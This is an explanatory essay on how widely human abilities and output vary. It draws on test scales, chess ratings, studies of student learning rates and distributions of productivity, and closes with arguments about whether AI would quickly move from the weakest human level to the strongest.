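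Tests often have too few hard questions to measure the most able people. Ruf notes that earlier tests for adults couldn't separate the very able from one another. The newer Stanford-Binet was meant to do better, and the highest score anyone had obtained on it was 592. The average adult scores between 510 and 515, so this person was nearly 80 points above average. If the SD were about 10 points, as it is for adults on the Woodcock-Johnson scale, that would be almost eight SDs, and we would expect nobody alive to score that high if scores followed a bell curve. The upper tail may be much thicker than a bell curve's, or the score may be an artefact. The Rasch model gives no finite estimate of ability for someone who answers every question correctly, because a higher ability would always fit the answers better. Scores close to perfect are therefore very uncertain.

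At the bottom of the range, IQ scores lose information that these scales keep. A child with a severe intellectual disability may get the lowest possible IQ twice despite learning a good deal in between. Farmer and Thurm used data from two studies that followed people with rare genetic conditions, and found that such floor effects made most scores based on rank unsuitable for tracking change. Ability scores worked best, but the assumption that scores follow a bell curve was doubtful for every type of score they examined.

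### Chess ratings

Chess players have a scale of the same kind. The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised a rating system in which the opponent takes the place of the problem, and the opponent's rating the place of its difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, or about 91% of the points in their games. As with W points, only differences between ratings have meaning.

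AI Impacts, which used chess ratings to track the progress of chess computers over decades, puts a beginner at about 800 and the world champion at about 2,800. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so the 2,000-point gap gives the champion odds of 100,000 to 1. Nobody has tested this figure with enough games between beginners and champions. It is inferred by linking beginners to club players, club players to masters, and masters to the champion, and it assumes that the formula holds over the whole range.

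Both scales use log-odds, so we can convert one into the other. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 10 W points or 191 Elo points, which makes the chess range about 105 W points. That is three times the range of the middle 95% of 26-year-olds in overall ability, and one and a half times the growth from age two to the peak. But the chess range compares a beginner with someone who has studied the game since childhood, so much of it may be a difference in training.

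The size of the range also depends on what counts as one contest. Without draws, a player rated 191 points above an opponent wins 75% of single games but 90% of best-of-five matches. If ratings came from matches instead of games, the same two players would be about 375 points apart. More luck in the game would narrow the gap. Log-odds scales therefore measure how reliably one person beats another, or solves a problem, which depends only partly on how different the two people are.

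### How a modest difference becomes all or nothing

The difference between two people's chances of success depends on the difficulty of the problem. Take one person at 540 W points and another at 500:

| Difficulty of the problem | Chance for the person at 540 | Chance for the person at 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 460 | 99.98% | 98.8% |
| 520 | 90% | 10% |
| 580 | 1.2% | 0.02% |

The ratio of their odds is 81 to 1 in every row. But an examiner who used only the easy problem would see almost no difference between them, while one who used only the middle problem would see one person nearly always succeed and the other nearly always fail. *Relative Proficiency* gives the same example in a school, where a pupil 40 points behind classmates of the same age has a 10% chance of completing tasks that the classmates complete 90% of the time.

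When a problem has many steps, a much smaller gap in ability has this effect. In a proof with 50 easy steps, a person whose ability is 40 points above the difficulty of every step would get each one right 98.8% of the time. Someone 17 points less able, or two SDs lower on the overall scale, would get each one right 92.4% of the time. The first person would have a 54% chance of getting all 50 right, and the second a 2% chance. This assumes that neither goes back to correct mistakes, though people often do. Still, a difference that hardly matters in everyday tasks could decide who finishes a long piece of reasoning.

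When problems are very hard, a fairly modest difference in ability can produce a large difference in scores. The Putnam competition, a yearly mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, has 12 problems worth 10 points each, and in many years the median score is no more than one or two points. AI Impacts cites a year in which a third of the contestants scored zero and someone scored 100. The ratio between those scores is infinite, but the difference in ability could be fairly modest. If all the problems were equally hard and there were no partial credit, someone with a 9% chance of solving each problem would score zero about a third of the time, while someone who solved ten of the 12 would have a chance of about 83% on each. Their odds differ by a factor of about 50, which is 36 W points, or two SDs of quantitative ability among adults. This is only a rough calculation,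 because real Putnam problems vary a lot in difficulty. The contestants are also far better at mathematics than most people, so the distance from the winner to the average adult must be much larger.

### Is the median person closer to a beginner or to the best?

DragonGod, the pseudonymous writer who started the online discussion in which Gwern defended a narrow range, made nearly the opposite claim. DragonGod argued that the median practitioner in mathematics, physics, programming, writing, music and many games is often much closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world. In chess, DragonGod put the gap between Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, and the median person at 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a "dumb human".

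An interval scale is enough to test this, because the claim compares two differences. Suppose the median person plays at a beginner's 800 and the best at 2,800. If the gap above the median is ten times the gap below it, the weak player is rated 600 and the median person would score about 76% against that player, which seems possible. If the gap above is 1,000 times as large, the median person and the weak player are two points apart and would be almost evenly matched. This could be true of people who barely know the rules, but the ratio would then reflect how few people study chess.

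On the W scale, the answer depends on whom we put at the bottom. The average 26-year-old is 71 points above the average two-year-old. If the bell curve held all the way up, the most able of eight billion people would be 6.3 SDs, or 54 points, above average, so the average adult would be closer to the best person alive than to a toddler. DragonGod's claim looks much better if we put an adult two SDs below average at the bottom, because that person is only 17 points below average and the gap to the best is three times as large. But this comparison is lopsided, because it sets someone from roughly the bottom 2% against one person in eight billion. If the people at both ends were equally rare, a bell curve would put the median exactly halfway between them.

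DragonGod also pointed out that the median person could not have invented general relativity before 1920 and cannot solve the great open problems of mathematics. Another participant called this circular, because such problems are famous for defeating almost everyone, and the median person would fail at them however narrow the human range was. Under the Rasch model, if all adults were within 10 W points of one another and a problem was 60 points above the ability of the best, the best would have odds of success of 1 to 729 and the weakest 1 to 2,187. Hundreds of people would fail for every one who succeeded, and those who succeeded would look like geniuses, though nobody's odds were more than three times anyone else's.

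DragonGod accepted the objection and broadened the claim to research in pure mathematics as a whole. Median people might contribute something, DragonGod argued, but their contributions would be much closer to those of the least able than to those of the best. This version isn't circular, but testing it would require knowing how often people of different abilities make progress on problems that weren't chosen for being out of reach, which neither W scores nor chess ratings can show.

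Another reply was that median performance in such fields depends mostly on training. A thousand years ago the median person couldn't write or do arithmetic, and schools have changed that. Training may explain much of the contrast between the two scales, since nearly everyone in the Woodcock-Johnson samples has spent years using words and numbers, while a chess beginner has hardly played. With as much practice as the champion, the beginner would be well above 800, but how far above would depend on how fast that person learns.

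## Do people differ much in how fast they learn?

Much of a chess champion's lead over a beginner may come from training. Researchers can separate the effects of training and ability by giving people the same training and comparing how fast they improve.

Training alone can greatly increase a person's digit span. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase reported on Steve Faloon, an undergraduate with an ordinary memory who could at first repeat about seven digits. After about 230 hours of practice over 20 months, he could repeat 79. His span had grown elevenfold, whereas untrained people seem to differ by a factor of three to five. Faloon was a keen runner and had learned to turn digits into running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He could still repeat only about six letters, because his method worked for digits and had not improved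 his memory for other things. Since the experiment had only one volunteer, it can't tell us whether most people would reach 79 digits in 230 hours, or whether some would need ten times as long.

### A straight line for every student

The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed in 1976 that most students learn at very similar rates under favorable conditions. A later report from the US National Academy of Sciences said that high-ability students learn faster. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) point out in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* that neither offered evidence. They had hoped to find fast learners and study what made them fast. They analyzed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 learners, using 27 datasets from tutoring software, online courses and educational games. The material included fractions, geometry, physics and Chinese vocabulary, and ranged from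 late elementary school to college level.

The researchers split each subject into small skills, which they call knowledge components. For example, a student who works from left to right will get 2 × 8 − 30 right, but 30 − 2 × 8 requires knowing that multiplication comes first. Those can count as two different skills. An answer counted as correct only if the student got it right on the first try without asking for a hint. The model then describes a student's progress on a skill as a straight line:

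log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

This resembles the Rasch model, except that ability grows by a fixed amount with each attempt. The starting level and the learning rate each have a part that depends on the student and a part that depends on the skill, so practising easy skills doesn't by itself make a student look like a fast learner.

The typical student began at about 65% correct, after a lesson or some reading, and gained about 0.09 in log-odds per attempt. Koedinger and colleagues defined mastery as 80% correct and calculated how many attempts different students would need to reach it:

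| Percentile | Attempts needed, students ranked by starting level | Attempts needed, students ranked by learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| 50th | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 75th | 3.7 | 6.9 |

The middle column assumes that everyone learns at the average rate, and the right-hand column assumes that everyone starts at the average level. A student who starts low needs more than nine extra attempts to catch up with one who starts high, but a slow learner needs only one more attempt than a fast learner.

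The size of this contrast depends partly on how long practice lasts. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by 0.83 in starting level and by 0.018 per attempt in learning rate, both in log-odds. The faster learner would need about 46 attempts at the same skill to gain a lead as large as the typical starting gap. Few students practise a skill that often, but people who spend decades in a profession practise far more.

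These percentiles also leave out the slowest and fastest quarters of the students. If rates follow a bell curve with an average of 0.09 and the reported SD of 0.015, the second-fastest student in a thousand would learn three times as fast as the second-slowest. Wechsler's method gives the same range for many simpler abilities.

Koedinger and colleagues checked whether their model could detect differences in learning rate. It recovered them from simulated data, and when the researchers applied it to the real data, they found that some skills are much quicker to learn than others. The estimates for students also stayed similar when the researchers used only hard skills or only easy ones. However, students' learning rates varied more than twice as much in language as in mathematics. The researchers suggest that language depends more on rote memory, while students of mathematics can often reach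 the same answer by different routes. For example, no general principle would let a learner of English work out that people say "the Atlantic Ocean" but not "the Lake Ontario".

### Where does a head start come from?

Koedinger and colleagues explain differences in starting level mainly by earlier practice. For example, a child who has measured flour for pancakes has already met fractions. They cite a study of mental rotation, in which people judge whether two pictures show the same object turned around. Adults are faster at this than children, but the two groups' learning curves match if adults are assumed to have had about 2,000 more opportunities to practise. On this view, achievement gaps come from unequal opportunities, and with good conditions and enough effort "anyone can learn anything they want".

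However, the students had already had a lesson or a reading assignment before the software recorded their first answer. Justin Skycak, a mathematics teacher, objects in *Critique of Paper* that the model therefore counts anything they learned from the lesson as prior knowledge. Suppose one student leaves the lesson at 75% correct and reaches 80% after three or four attempts, while another leaves at 55% and needs 13 attempts to reach 80%. In log-odds, the first gains 0.29 over about 3.5 attempts and the second gains 1.19 over 13, so their learning rates are nearly the same, at about 0.08 and 0.09 per attempt. The model would give the same result whether the first student had seen the material years ago or had understood it within minutes of hearing it explained.

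Suppose the two students go on to learn 100 new skills. If the first student did better only because they had met the earlier material before, that advantage disappears when both start on something unfamiliar. Two students who differ only in the measured learning rate would need 690 and 790 attempts. If the first student instead learned more from the lesson, the advantage returns with every new skill, and the two will need about 370 and 1,310 attempts. The same table is therefore compatible with either a 14% or a 3.5-fold difference in learning speed between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Testing students before the lesson as well as after it would help to decide between these explanations, as a reader of The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* pointed out.

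Skycak's further claim that the measured learning rates differ by a factor of two is probably mistaken. The faster group improves by 2.56 percentage points per attempt and the slower group by 1.70, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio rises to two in log-odds only if the faster group starts at 75% and the slower at 55%. Those starting points come from a separate ranking of the students, and the fast learners aren't necessarily the students who started high.

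Skycak saw a more extreme difference in his own teaching. He taught calculus to a class of five eighth-graders, who each answered about 4,000 questions and averaged 3.6 out of 5 on a national exam. He also tutored a boy for an hour a week, who did about 400 problems in a year and got a 5. Skycak thinks the boy generalized much further from each explanation and forgot much less between lessons. This is an anecdote about one exceptional pupil, who had already spent three years talking about mathematics with Skycak every weekend. Still, a tenfold difference in practice is hard to reconcile with the idea that everybody needs about the same amount.

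These results may be compatible if, as Skycak also suggests, the software divides the material into such small steps that nearly everyone can take them at the same rate. Fast learners might be able to take bigger steps, but the software gives them no chance to. The model also counts attempts, not minutes, so someone who needs twice as long for each exercise can have the same learning rate as everyone else.

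### The replications

In 2024 Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali applied the model to more than 15,000 students and six mathematics topics (*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*). All three work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the tutoring software the students used. Depending on the topic, students at the 75th percentile gained between about 4% and 30% more per attempt than those at the 25th. Starting levels again varied much more. But Simpson and colleagues warned that "all is not well" with the model, because its estimates of the average starting level were surprisingly uncertain.

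*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) reports a similar pattern in more than 612,000 interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students with weaker mathematics backgrounds started lower on the topics that needed mathematics, but they learned at almost the same rate as other students.

Much tutoring software stops giving practice on a skill once a student seems to have mastered it, which can distort the data. The best replication for checking whether this matters is *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), by Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, who work for the company behind the app Campus AI. The app uses language models to write exercises from students' own study materials, and it chooses skills mostly at random, with little adjustment for how well the student is doing. The study analysed about 366,000 answers from 7,161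 students. Students at the 25th and 75th percentiles needed 12.2 and 2.8 attempts when ranked by starting level, and 8.3 and 7.0 when ranked by learning rate. These figures are very close to Koedinger's.

### How software can hide fast learners

If software moves students on after three correct answers in a row, a fast learner might finish a skill in five attempts and a slow learner in 25. From the sixth attempt on, the records contain only the slow learner's answers, so a curve that averages over everyone still practising will look too flat. Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek simulated students who all improved at the same steady rate in *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models*. The average curve showed the improvement clearly when every student did every exercise, but it was much flatter and noisier under the three-in-a-row rule.

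The error can also make learning look faster. In another of their simulations, students had a 25% chance of knowing a skill at the start and an 8% chance of learning it at each attempt. The researchers fitted a model of exactly the right form to data collected with the stopping rule, and estimated those chances as 72% and 23%.

Koedinger and colleagues fit a separate line for each student, which avoids the crudest form of this problem. But a fast learner who leaves after five attempts provides little information about the line's slope. When a student has few answers, the model pulls the estimated learning rate towards the average, because an unusual result could easily be luck. This is a sensible way to estimate one student's rate, but across a group it makes the estimated rates more alike than the true ones. The Campus AI data have the same weakness, since the median student had only three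 skills with enough answers to include.

*Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) refitted the model to 26 of the original 27 datasets and closely reproduced the published results. It then used the model's direct estimate of the spread among students, which the pull towards the average doesn't distort in the same way. The median SD was 0.025, compared with the 0.015 that Koedinger and colleagues had reported for the individual estimates. With an average rate of 0.088, this raises the ratio between the second and 999th learners in a thousand from three to about 12.

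Lee and colleagues mainly examined what happens when students practise for very different lengths of time. In one college course, the typical student made five attempts at a skill, but the longest sequence of attempts was 326. Sequences of more than ten attempts were 16% of all sequences but contained 80% of the answers. People usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to five attempts tends to be steeper than one fitted to 300. The estimated learning rate therefore partly reflects how long someone kept practising.

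To make the students more comparable, Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where they could do this, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. The average learning rate also rose, by a median of 18%, but that explains only a small part of the increase in spread. In nine datasets they could also fit short and long sequences separately, and in all nine the spread in learning rates was larger among the short sequences, by a median of 233%. In one high-school geometry dataset, the SD was 0.103 for short sequences and 0.014 for long ones.

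By a rough calculation from the capped data, students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of learning rate would need about eight and five attempts to reach mastery, instead of the eight and seven in the original table. This assumes that the SD of learning rate rises by 118% from 0.025 and that the average rate is 0.126. Students at the same percentiles of starting level would need about nine and two attempts. Starting level would still matter more, but the difference in learning rate would no longer be so small.

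Lee and colleagues don't claim that the larger spread is the true one. Short sequences come from a mix of students who mastered a skill quickly and students who gave up, and a straight line only approximates any student's progress. Simpson and colleagues had predicted more variation in exercises where every student gets the same number of attempts. We therefore don't know whether people differ a little or a lot in learning rate under equal conditions, even for the students in these datasets.

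### Time to reach the same standard

Older experiments avoided some of these problems by teaching everyone the same material to the same standard and measuring how long it took. In a study for the US Army published in 1969, Fox, Taylor and Caylor trained recruits with high, middling and low scores on the Army's aptitude test. The tasks ranged from simple monitoring to assembling a rifle and plotting positions on a map. Recruits with low scores typically took about two to four times as long to train as those with high scores.

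This ratio is much larger than the 14% in Koedinger's table, but the two figures measure different things. The Army's ratio includes everything a recruit learned from the instructor's explanation and demonstration, which Koedinger's model counts as part of the starting level. It also compares groups further apart than the 25th and 75th percentiles. Koedinger's ratio for students ranked by starting level, about three and a half, is in the same range as the Army's. Some recruits may have handled rifles or maps before, so earlier practice could also explain part of the Army's ratio.

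Unfamiliar vocabulary reduces that problem. In 2018 Christopher Zerr and colleagues had 281 adults learn pairs of Lithuanian and English words, which few of them could have known. People differed reliably in how quickly they learned the pairs, and the quicker learners remembered more later, although they spent less time studying. If the same holds for other subjects, measures of learning speed that ignore forgetting understate how far apart people end up. But this was a rote memory task, and Koedinger and colleagues also found their largest differences in language.

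None of these studies covers the whole human range. According to The Hechinger Report, the datasets didn't include research on children with disabilities, and Koedinger thinks students probably learn at different rates with paper and pencil, where they have to check their own work and look for help. At the upper end, reaching 80% on a school exercise is far from doing original mathematics. Koedinger and colleagues expect that anyone with good conditions and enough practice could master advanced calculus, but they are extrapolating from much smaller skills.

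Hofstadter, who had objected that Einstein belonged far to the right on Yudkowsky's line, had a personal reason to doubt that practice is always enough. In a passage quoted by Skycak, he describes hitting an "abstraction ceiling" as a graduate student in mathematics. He had assumed that his ability to absorb abstract ideas would keep growing with experience, as it had at school and college. Instead he absorbed new ideas very slowly, if at all, and had to keep going back over them because they didn't stick. Someone in that position may need longer than a working life to reach a professional's standard.

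## Why do the best produce so much more than the rest?

Even among people who reach a professional's standard, some produce many times as much as others. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley published figures on the papers and patents of research staff in government, industrial and university laboratories. According to AI Impacts' summary, the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener 1968) describes a typical case in which, over four years, more than a third of the staff published nothing and a very small fraction wrote a large share of the papers.

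The ratio of the best to the worst is infinite in such a laboratory, but that overstates the difference. Suppose a researcher writes one paper every eight years on average, at random times. About 61% of the four-year periods in that person's career will contain no papers, so a researcher with a count of zero may still have a low rate of output.

People in ordinary jobs differ much less. *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) estimated the SD of workers' output as a share of the average. It was 19% in jobs that require little information processing, such as mail carrier, 32% in jobs of medium complexity, such as cook, and 48% in highly complex jobs, such as physician. It was considerably larger in sales. These estimates are for job applicants, who vary more than the people employers hire. A mail carrier one SD above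 average does about 1.5 times as much as one who is one SD below. The ratio is 1.9 for cooks and 2.8 for physicians.

If output follows a bell curve, the second-best of a thousand workers in the simplest jobs produces about 3.7 times as much as the second-worst, a ratio near the top of Wechsler's table. For the most complex jobs, the same formula gives the weakest workers negative output, but Hunter and colleagues found that output in those jobs did not follow a bell curve.

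### Eight hurdles

Shockley thought that publishing a paper takes several separate abilities. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's discussion of the 1957 paper, lists eight. A researcher has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, profit from criticism, have the determination to submit the paper, and persist with whatever changes the journal wants. If p₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second, and so on, then

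output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight hurdles will produce about 26 times (1.5⁸) as much as the average researcher. For example, if the average researcher has a 50% chance at each hurdle, one idea in 256 becomes a paper. A colleague with a 75% chance at each will publish one idea in ten.

The model produces large gaps in output only if the hurdles are hard. If the average researcher had a 90% chance of clearing each one, even a perfect researcher would publish only 2.3 times as much. The model also helps explain why so many people publish little or nothing. A researcher who is average at seven of the hurdles but has only a 5% chance of clearing the eighth, perhaps because they hate submitting work, will produce a tenth of the average.

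When many factors multiply to produce output, output tends to be log-normal, meaning that its logarithm roughly follows a bell curve. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent contributions of similar size tends towards a bell curve. Each SD on the log scale therefore multiplies output by the same amount. If one SD doubles output, people one, two and three SDs above the median produce 2, 4 and 8 times as much as the median person, and people equally far below produce a half, a quarter and an eighth as much. Most people are bunched near the bottom, with a long tail of very productive ones. If physicians' output is log-normal with an SD of 48% of the mean, then among 1,000 physicians ranked from least to most productive, the 999th does about 15 times as much as the second.

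### Can narrow abilities produce wide output?

Gwern's argument that the human range is narrow relies on this kind of multiplication. The most prolific person in a thousand may publish over a hundred papers, but the factors behind that output (Gwern named intelligence, ideas and work) might each vary only two- or threefold.

Three threefold ranges multiply to a 27-fold range only if the same people are at the top, or the bottom, of all three. If the factors are independent and log-normal, that hardly ever happens, and the ratio between the second and the 999th person in a thousand is 3 to the power of √3, or 6.7. With eight such factors, the ratio is 3 to the power of √8, or 22, and about one person in five billion would produce 26 times as much as the median, as in Shockley's example.

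But the factors are probably not independent, since mental test scores correlate with one another. If the logarithms of the eight factors had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the overall ratio would rise from 22 to about 240. About one person in 5,000 would then produce at least 26 times the median output. Nobody has measured the correlations between Shockley's eight abilities. People who have good ideas may well also write well, while persistence after a rejection could be unrelated to either ability. Several readers of the ecologist's article also pointed out that researchers can make up for a weak ability by working with someone who has it.

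Narrow abilities could therefore produce very wide output, but this doesn't show that abilities are narrow. It also doesn't solve Gwern's puzzle about the two- to threefold ratios, because one component could have had a range of 1 to 10,000 and dominated the others. Shockley also considered a second explanation, in which thinking power itself is log-normal because associations between ideas multiply. A single mental ability would then have a wide range, and differences in the number of papers people produce would reflect it.

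### How heavy are the tails?

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that wide differences in output are the rule. They gathered 198 samples totaling 633,263 people. For 490,185 researchers in 54 fields, they counted articles in each field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. For 17,750 entertainers, they mostly counted award nominations, and for 42,745 politicians, elections won or time in office. For athletes, they counted successes, such as goals and wins, and failures, such as fielding errors and yellow cards.

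They then checked whether a bell curve or a power law fitted each sample better. Under a power law, the number of people above a given level of output falls by the same factor every time that level doubles, so extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. The power law fitted better in 186 of the 198 samples. Its worst results were among politicians, where it won in 31 of 42. The bell curve badly underestimated the number of stars:

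| Group | Level of output | People expected from a bell curve | People observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,006 agriculture researchers | 10 or more articles | 35 | 460 |
| 3,313 Grammy nominees | more than 10 nominations | 5 | 64 |
| 8,976 members of the US House of Representatives | more than 13 terms | 13 | 173 |

However, it is easy to fit these data better than a bell curve does. The agriculture researchers averaged 1.91 articles with an SD of 2.54. A bell curve with those values puts 36% of them below one article, but everyone in the sample had written at least one, because that was how O'Boyle and Aguinis found them. The two didn't test a log-normal curve, which also has a long upper tail. In their literature review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd warn that log-normal data are hard to tell from a power law. They give this research little weight because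 they doubt its statistical methods.

They prefer to ask how much of the total comes from the top 1%:

| Output | Share from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | 3.0% |
| Medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 3.7% |
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Citations of those scientists' papers | 7.2% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 46% |

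Start-up equity is even more concentrated. In a sample from the start-up investor Y Combinator, around 1% of founders held 80% of the equity, according to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021). Some groups in the table are much more selected than others, so small differences between rows mean little. But the top scientists' share of papers is hardly larger than the top cooks' share of cooking. The enormous shares come from sales and company values, where one success can reach millions of customers at little extra cost, while a cook can make only a limited number of meals.

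### What the counts leave out

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme results came from how O'Boyle and Aguinis had measured performance. They listed seven conditions that a measure must meet to show how performance is distributed, including that it cover the full range of performers, a fixed period and comparable jobs.

Leaving out the weaker performers can create a long tail by itself. Suppose an ability follows a bell curve and a profession admits only people more than two SDs above the mean. Half of those admitted will be less than 0.28 SDs above the cutoff, while the top 1% will be more than 1.5 SDs above it. Within the profession, most people will be clustered near the cutoff and a few will be far above it, although the population as a whole has no unusual tail. The researchers with at least one article in a top journal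 are a selected group like this, as are Grammy nominees.

Career totals have a different problem, because they grow with opportunity. The 3,932 basketball players in O'Boyle and Aguinis's data scored an average of 2,671 points in their National Basketball Association (NBA) careers, with an SD of 4,308. Much of that spread comes from the difference between playing for a few weeks and playing for 15 years. When Beck and colleagues looked at points per minute on court, the long tail disappeared. Career turnovers, which are losses of the ball to the other team, also have a long tail, with an average of 428 and an SD of 604. Playing time could explain this too, since only players good enough to stay on court for years can lose the ball thousands of times. That is a simpler explanation than the power law, which O'Boyle and Aguinis took the turnovers to support further.

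O'Boyle and Aguinis had tried to rule this out by looking at single teams in a single season. The power law still fit better in 84 of 94 samples of successes and 52 of 67 samples of failures. But most of these samples were tiny, and players on the same team get very different amounts of playing time. Points per minute is an imperfect measure of ability too, because coaches give more minutes to better players, so dividing by minutes removes some of the effect of ability along with the effect of opportunity.

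### The tenfold programmer

The best-known claim about differences in output is that some programmers are ten times as productive as others. Daniel and Todd mention even bolder versions. A widely read Netflix slide deck claims, without giving a source, that in creative work the best are ten times better than the average, and a Google executive reportedly put the difference in value at 300 times.

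Much of this goes back to an experiment that Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant published in 1968. They had 12 experienced programmers write and debug the same programs, mainly to compare working interactively at a terminal with handing programs in and waiting for the results. The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug one of the programs and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1.

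The computer scientist Lutz Prechelt reanalysed the result in 1999 and called the ratio misleading, because it mixed people who had worked at a terminal with people who had to wait, and because it depended entirely on two individuals. He collected working times from many other experiments and compared the medians of the slowest and fastest quarters. The slow group typically took two to three times as long as the fast group, and rarely more than four times as long.

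These results compare people much closer to the middle than the claim of a tenfold programmer does. The medians of the top and bottom quarters are at the 87.5th and 12.5th percentiles. If working times are log-normal, a ratio of two between those percentiles implies a ratio of six between the second and the 999th programmer in a thousand, and a ratio of three implies 18. A tenfold gap between the best and worst in a large group is therefore quite plausible. The same calculation puts the gap between the best and the average at only 2.5 to four times, so a tenfold gap there is implausible.

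Even these estimates describe one task each. A programmer who loses a day to an obscure bug may be fast the following week, so differences in average speed over a year should be smaller. But most of Prechelt's data came from students, who are probably more alike than the programmers in a large company. Experiments also give everyone the same program to write, while in a job some of the largest differences may come from choosing what to write.

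### Luck and accumulated advantage

A researcher whose first papers attract attention may get more funding, better students and better colleagues, which make the next papers easier to write. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the gospel verse saying that those who have will be given more. It can turn small early differences into large ones, or create large differences between people who started out equally able. The ecologist who wrote about Shockley hopes this explanation is wrong, because the hurdle model at least gives people something to work on.

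Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the mechanism with songs in 2006. Over 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the titles. The others were split into eight separate groups and could also see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. The most popular songs took a larger share of downloads in these groups than among people who saw only the titles, and the top songs differed from group to group. One song of middling appeal ranked first in one group and 40th in another. Quality mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song's popularity was a poor guide to how much better it was than the others.

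Differences between people matter more in scientific careers, because scientists get many attempts. In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues modelled the citations of 2,887 physicists, in work that Daniel and Todd describe in detail. In their model, a paper's citations are the product of a personal factor, which stays the same throughout a career, and a luck factor, which is drawn afresh for every paper. Luck explained most of the variation between papers but largely averaged out over a whole career. A version of the model that gave every physicist the same personal factor did not fit the data.

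A physicist at the 99.9th percentile of the personal factor gets about four times as many citations per paper as the median physicist. Because the model is log-normal, one at the 0.1th percentile gets about a quarter of the median, so the ratio between the two is roughly 17. This is much larger than Wechsler's ratios, even though all 2,887 physicists in the sample had kept publishing for at least 20 years.

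Sinatra and colleagues call the personal factor an ability, but it also includes anything else that stays with a physicist for decades, such as a popular specialty or a post at a famous university. Growing reputation is a less likely explanation. If it mattered a great deal, later papers should get more citations than early ones, but any of a physicist's papers was equally likely to be the most cited. This evidence doesn't rule out an advantage that a physicist already had at the start of their career.

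Better evidence that ability matters comes from a test people take before their careers begin. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé followed contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day exam for school students that is scored out of 42. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. Over 20 points, that compounds to 1.7 times as many publications and 2.4 times as many citations. Some of this could also be accumulated advantage, because a high score helps a student get into a good university. Still, the contestants were all among the best young mathematicians in their countries, and their scores predicted some of the differences in their output decades later.

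### From output back to ability

Physicists, programmers and olympiad contestants have already passed many rounds of selection, as AI Impacts notes, so most of them are well above average. The range of ability within a profession is therefore narrower than in the whole population, and a large difference in output there may come from a fairly small difference in ability. The range of output must be wider in the whole population than in any profession, because the average adult would write no physics papers at all.

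How small a difference in ability could explain the gap in output depends on how steeply output rises with ability, which nobody knows. Suppose the most able physicist has 1.4 times as much of some ability as the least able. To produce a 17-fold range in citations per paper, citations would have to rise with roughly the eighth power of that ability, much as they would if it helped at each of Shockley's eight hurdles. If citations were proportional to ability, the most able physicist would need 17 times as much as the least able. Citation counts alone can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would need to measure the ability separately, on a scale with a true zero, and the measures that have one, such as reaction time and digit span, cover only a small part of what a physicist does. The same problem affects forecasts that use differences in judgement among AI researchers as an input.

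Output is a better measure of how much differences in ability matter. If a 50% advantage at every step yields 26 times as many papers, a laboratory would need 26 average researchers to match one outstanding one, however close their abilities are. For some problems even 26 wouldn't be enough, because if none of them can find a proof alone, they may not find it together either.

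## Do similar brains, or comparisons with animals, show that the gap is small?

One argument for a narrow human range doesn't rely on test scores or output. It starts from anatomy:

1. Human brains share one design and are nearly the same size.
2. The brains of different animals, such as a mouse and a chimpanzee, differ far more.
3. So people must be close together in ability, compared with the distances between animals.
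4. So once engineers have built an AI as able as the weakest person, they need little extra work to make it more able than the strongest.

Either step 3, the narrow-range claim, or step 4, the short-crossing claim, could be right while the other is wrong. AI Impacts tests step 3 by applying the same reasoning to running. Runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest people are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. Similar brains may therefore not guarantee similar abilities.

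Grace disputes step 4 with an analogy. A yard is full of rocket cars that look alike, but some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl, perhaps because of a broken fuel tank. Someone could repair a broken one in an afternoon, because it already contains almost all the design work. An inventor whose home-made car is nearly as fast as the slowest rocket car might expect to catch up with the fastest soon, but turning the home-made car into a rocket car might take two centuries. Similarly, the brain of a person with a severe cognitive impairment contains most of the design of a brain without one, but an AI with the same test scores as that person may not.

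Grace gives the extreme example of a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of dead people years ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it was about to surpass living people.

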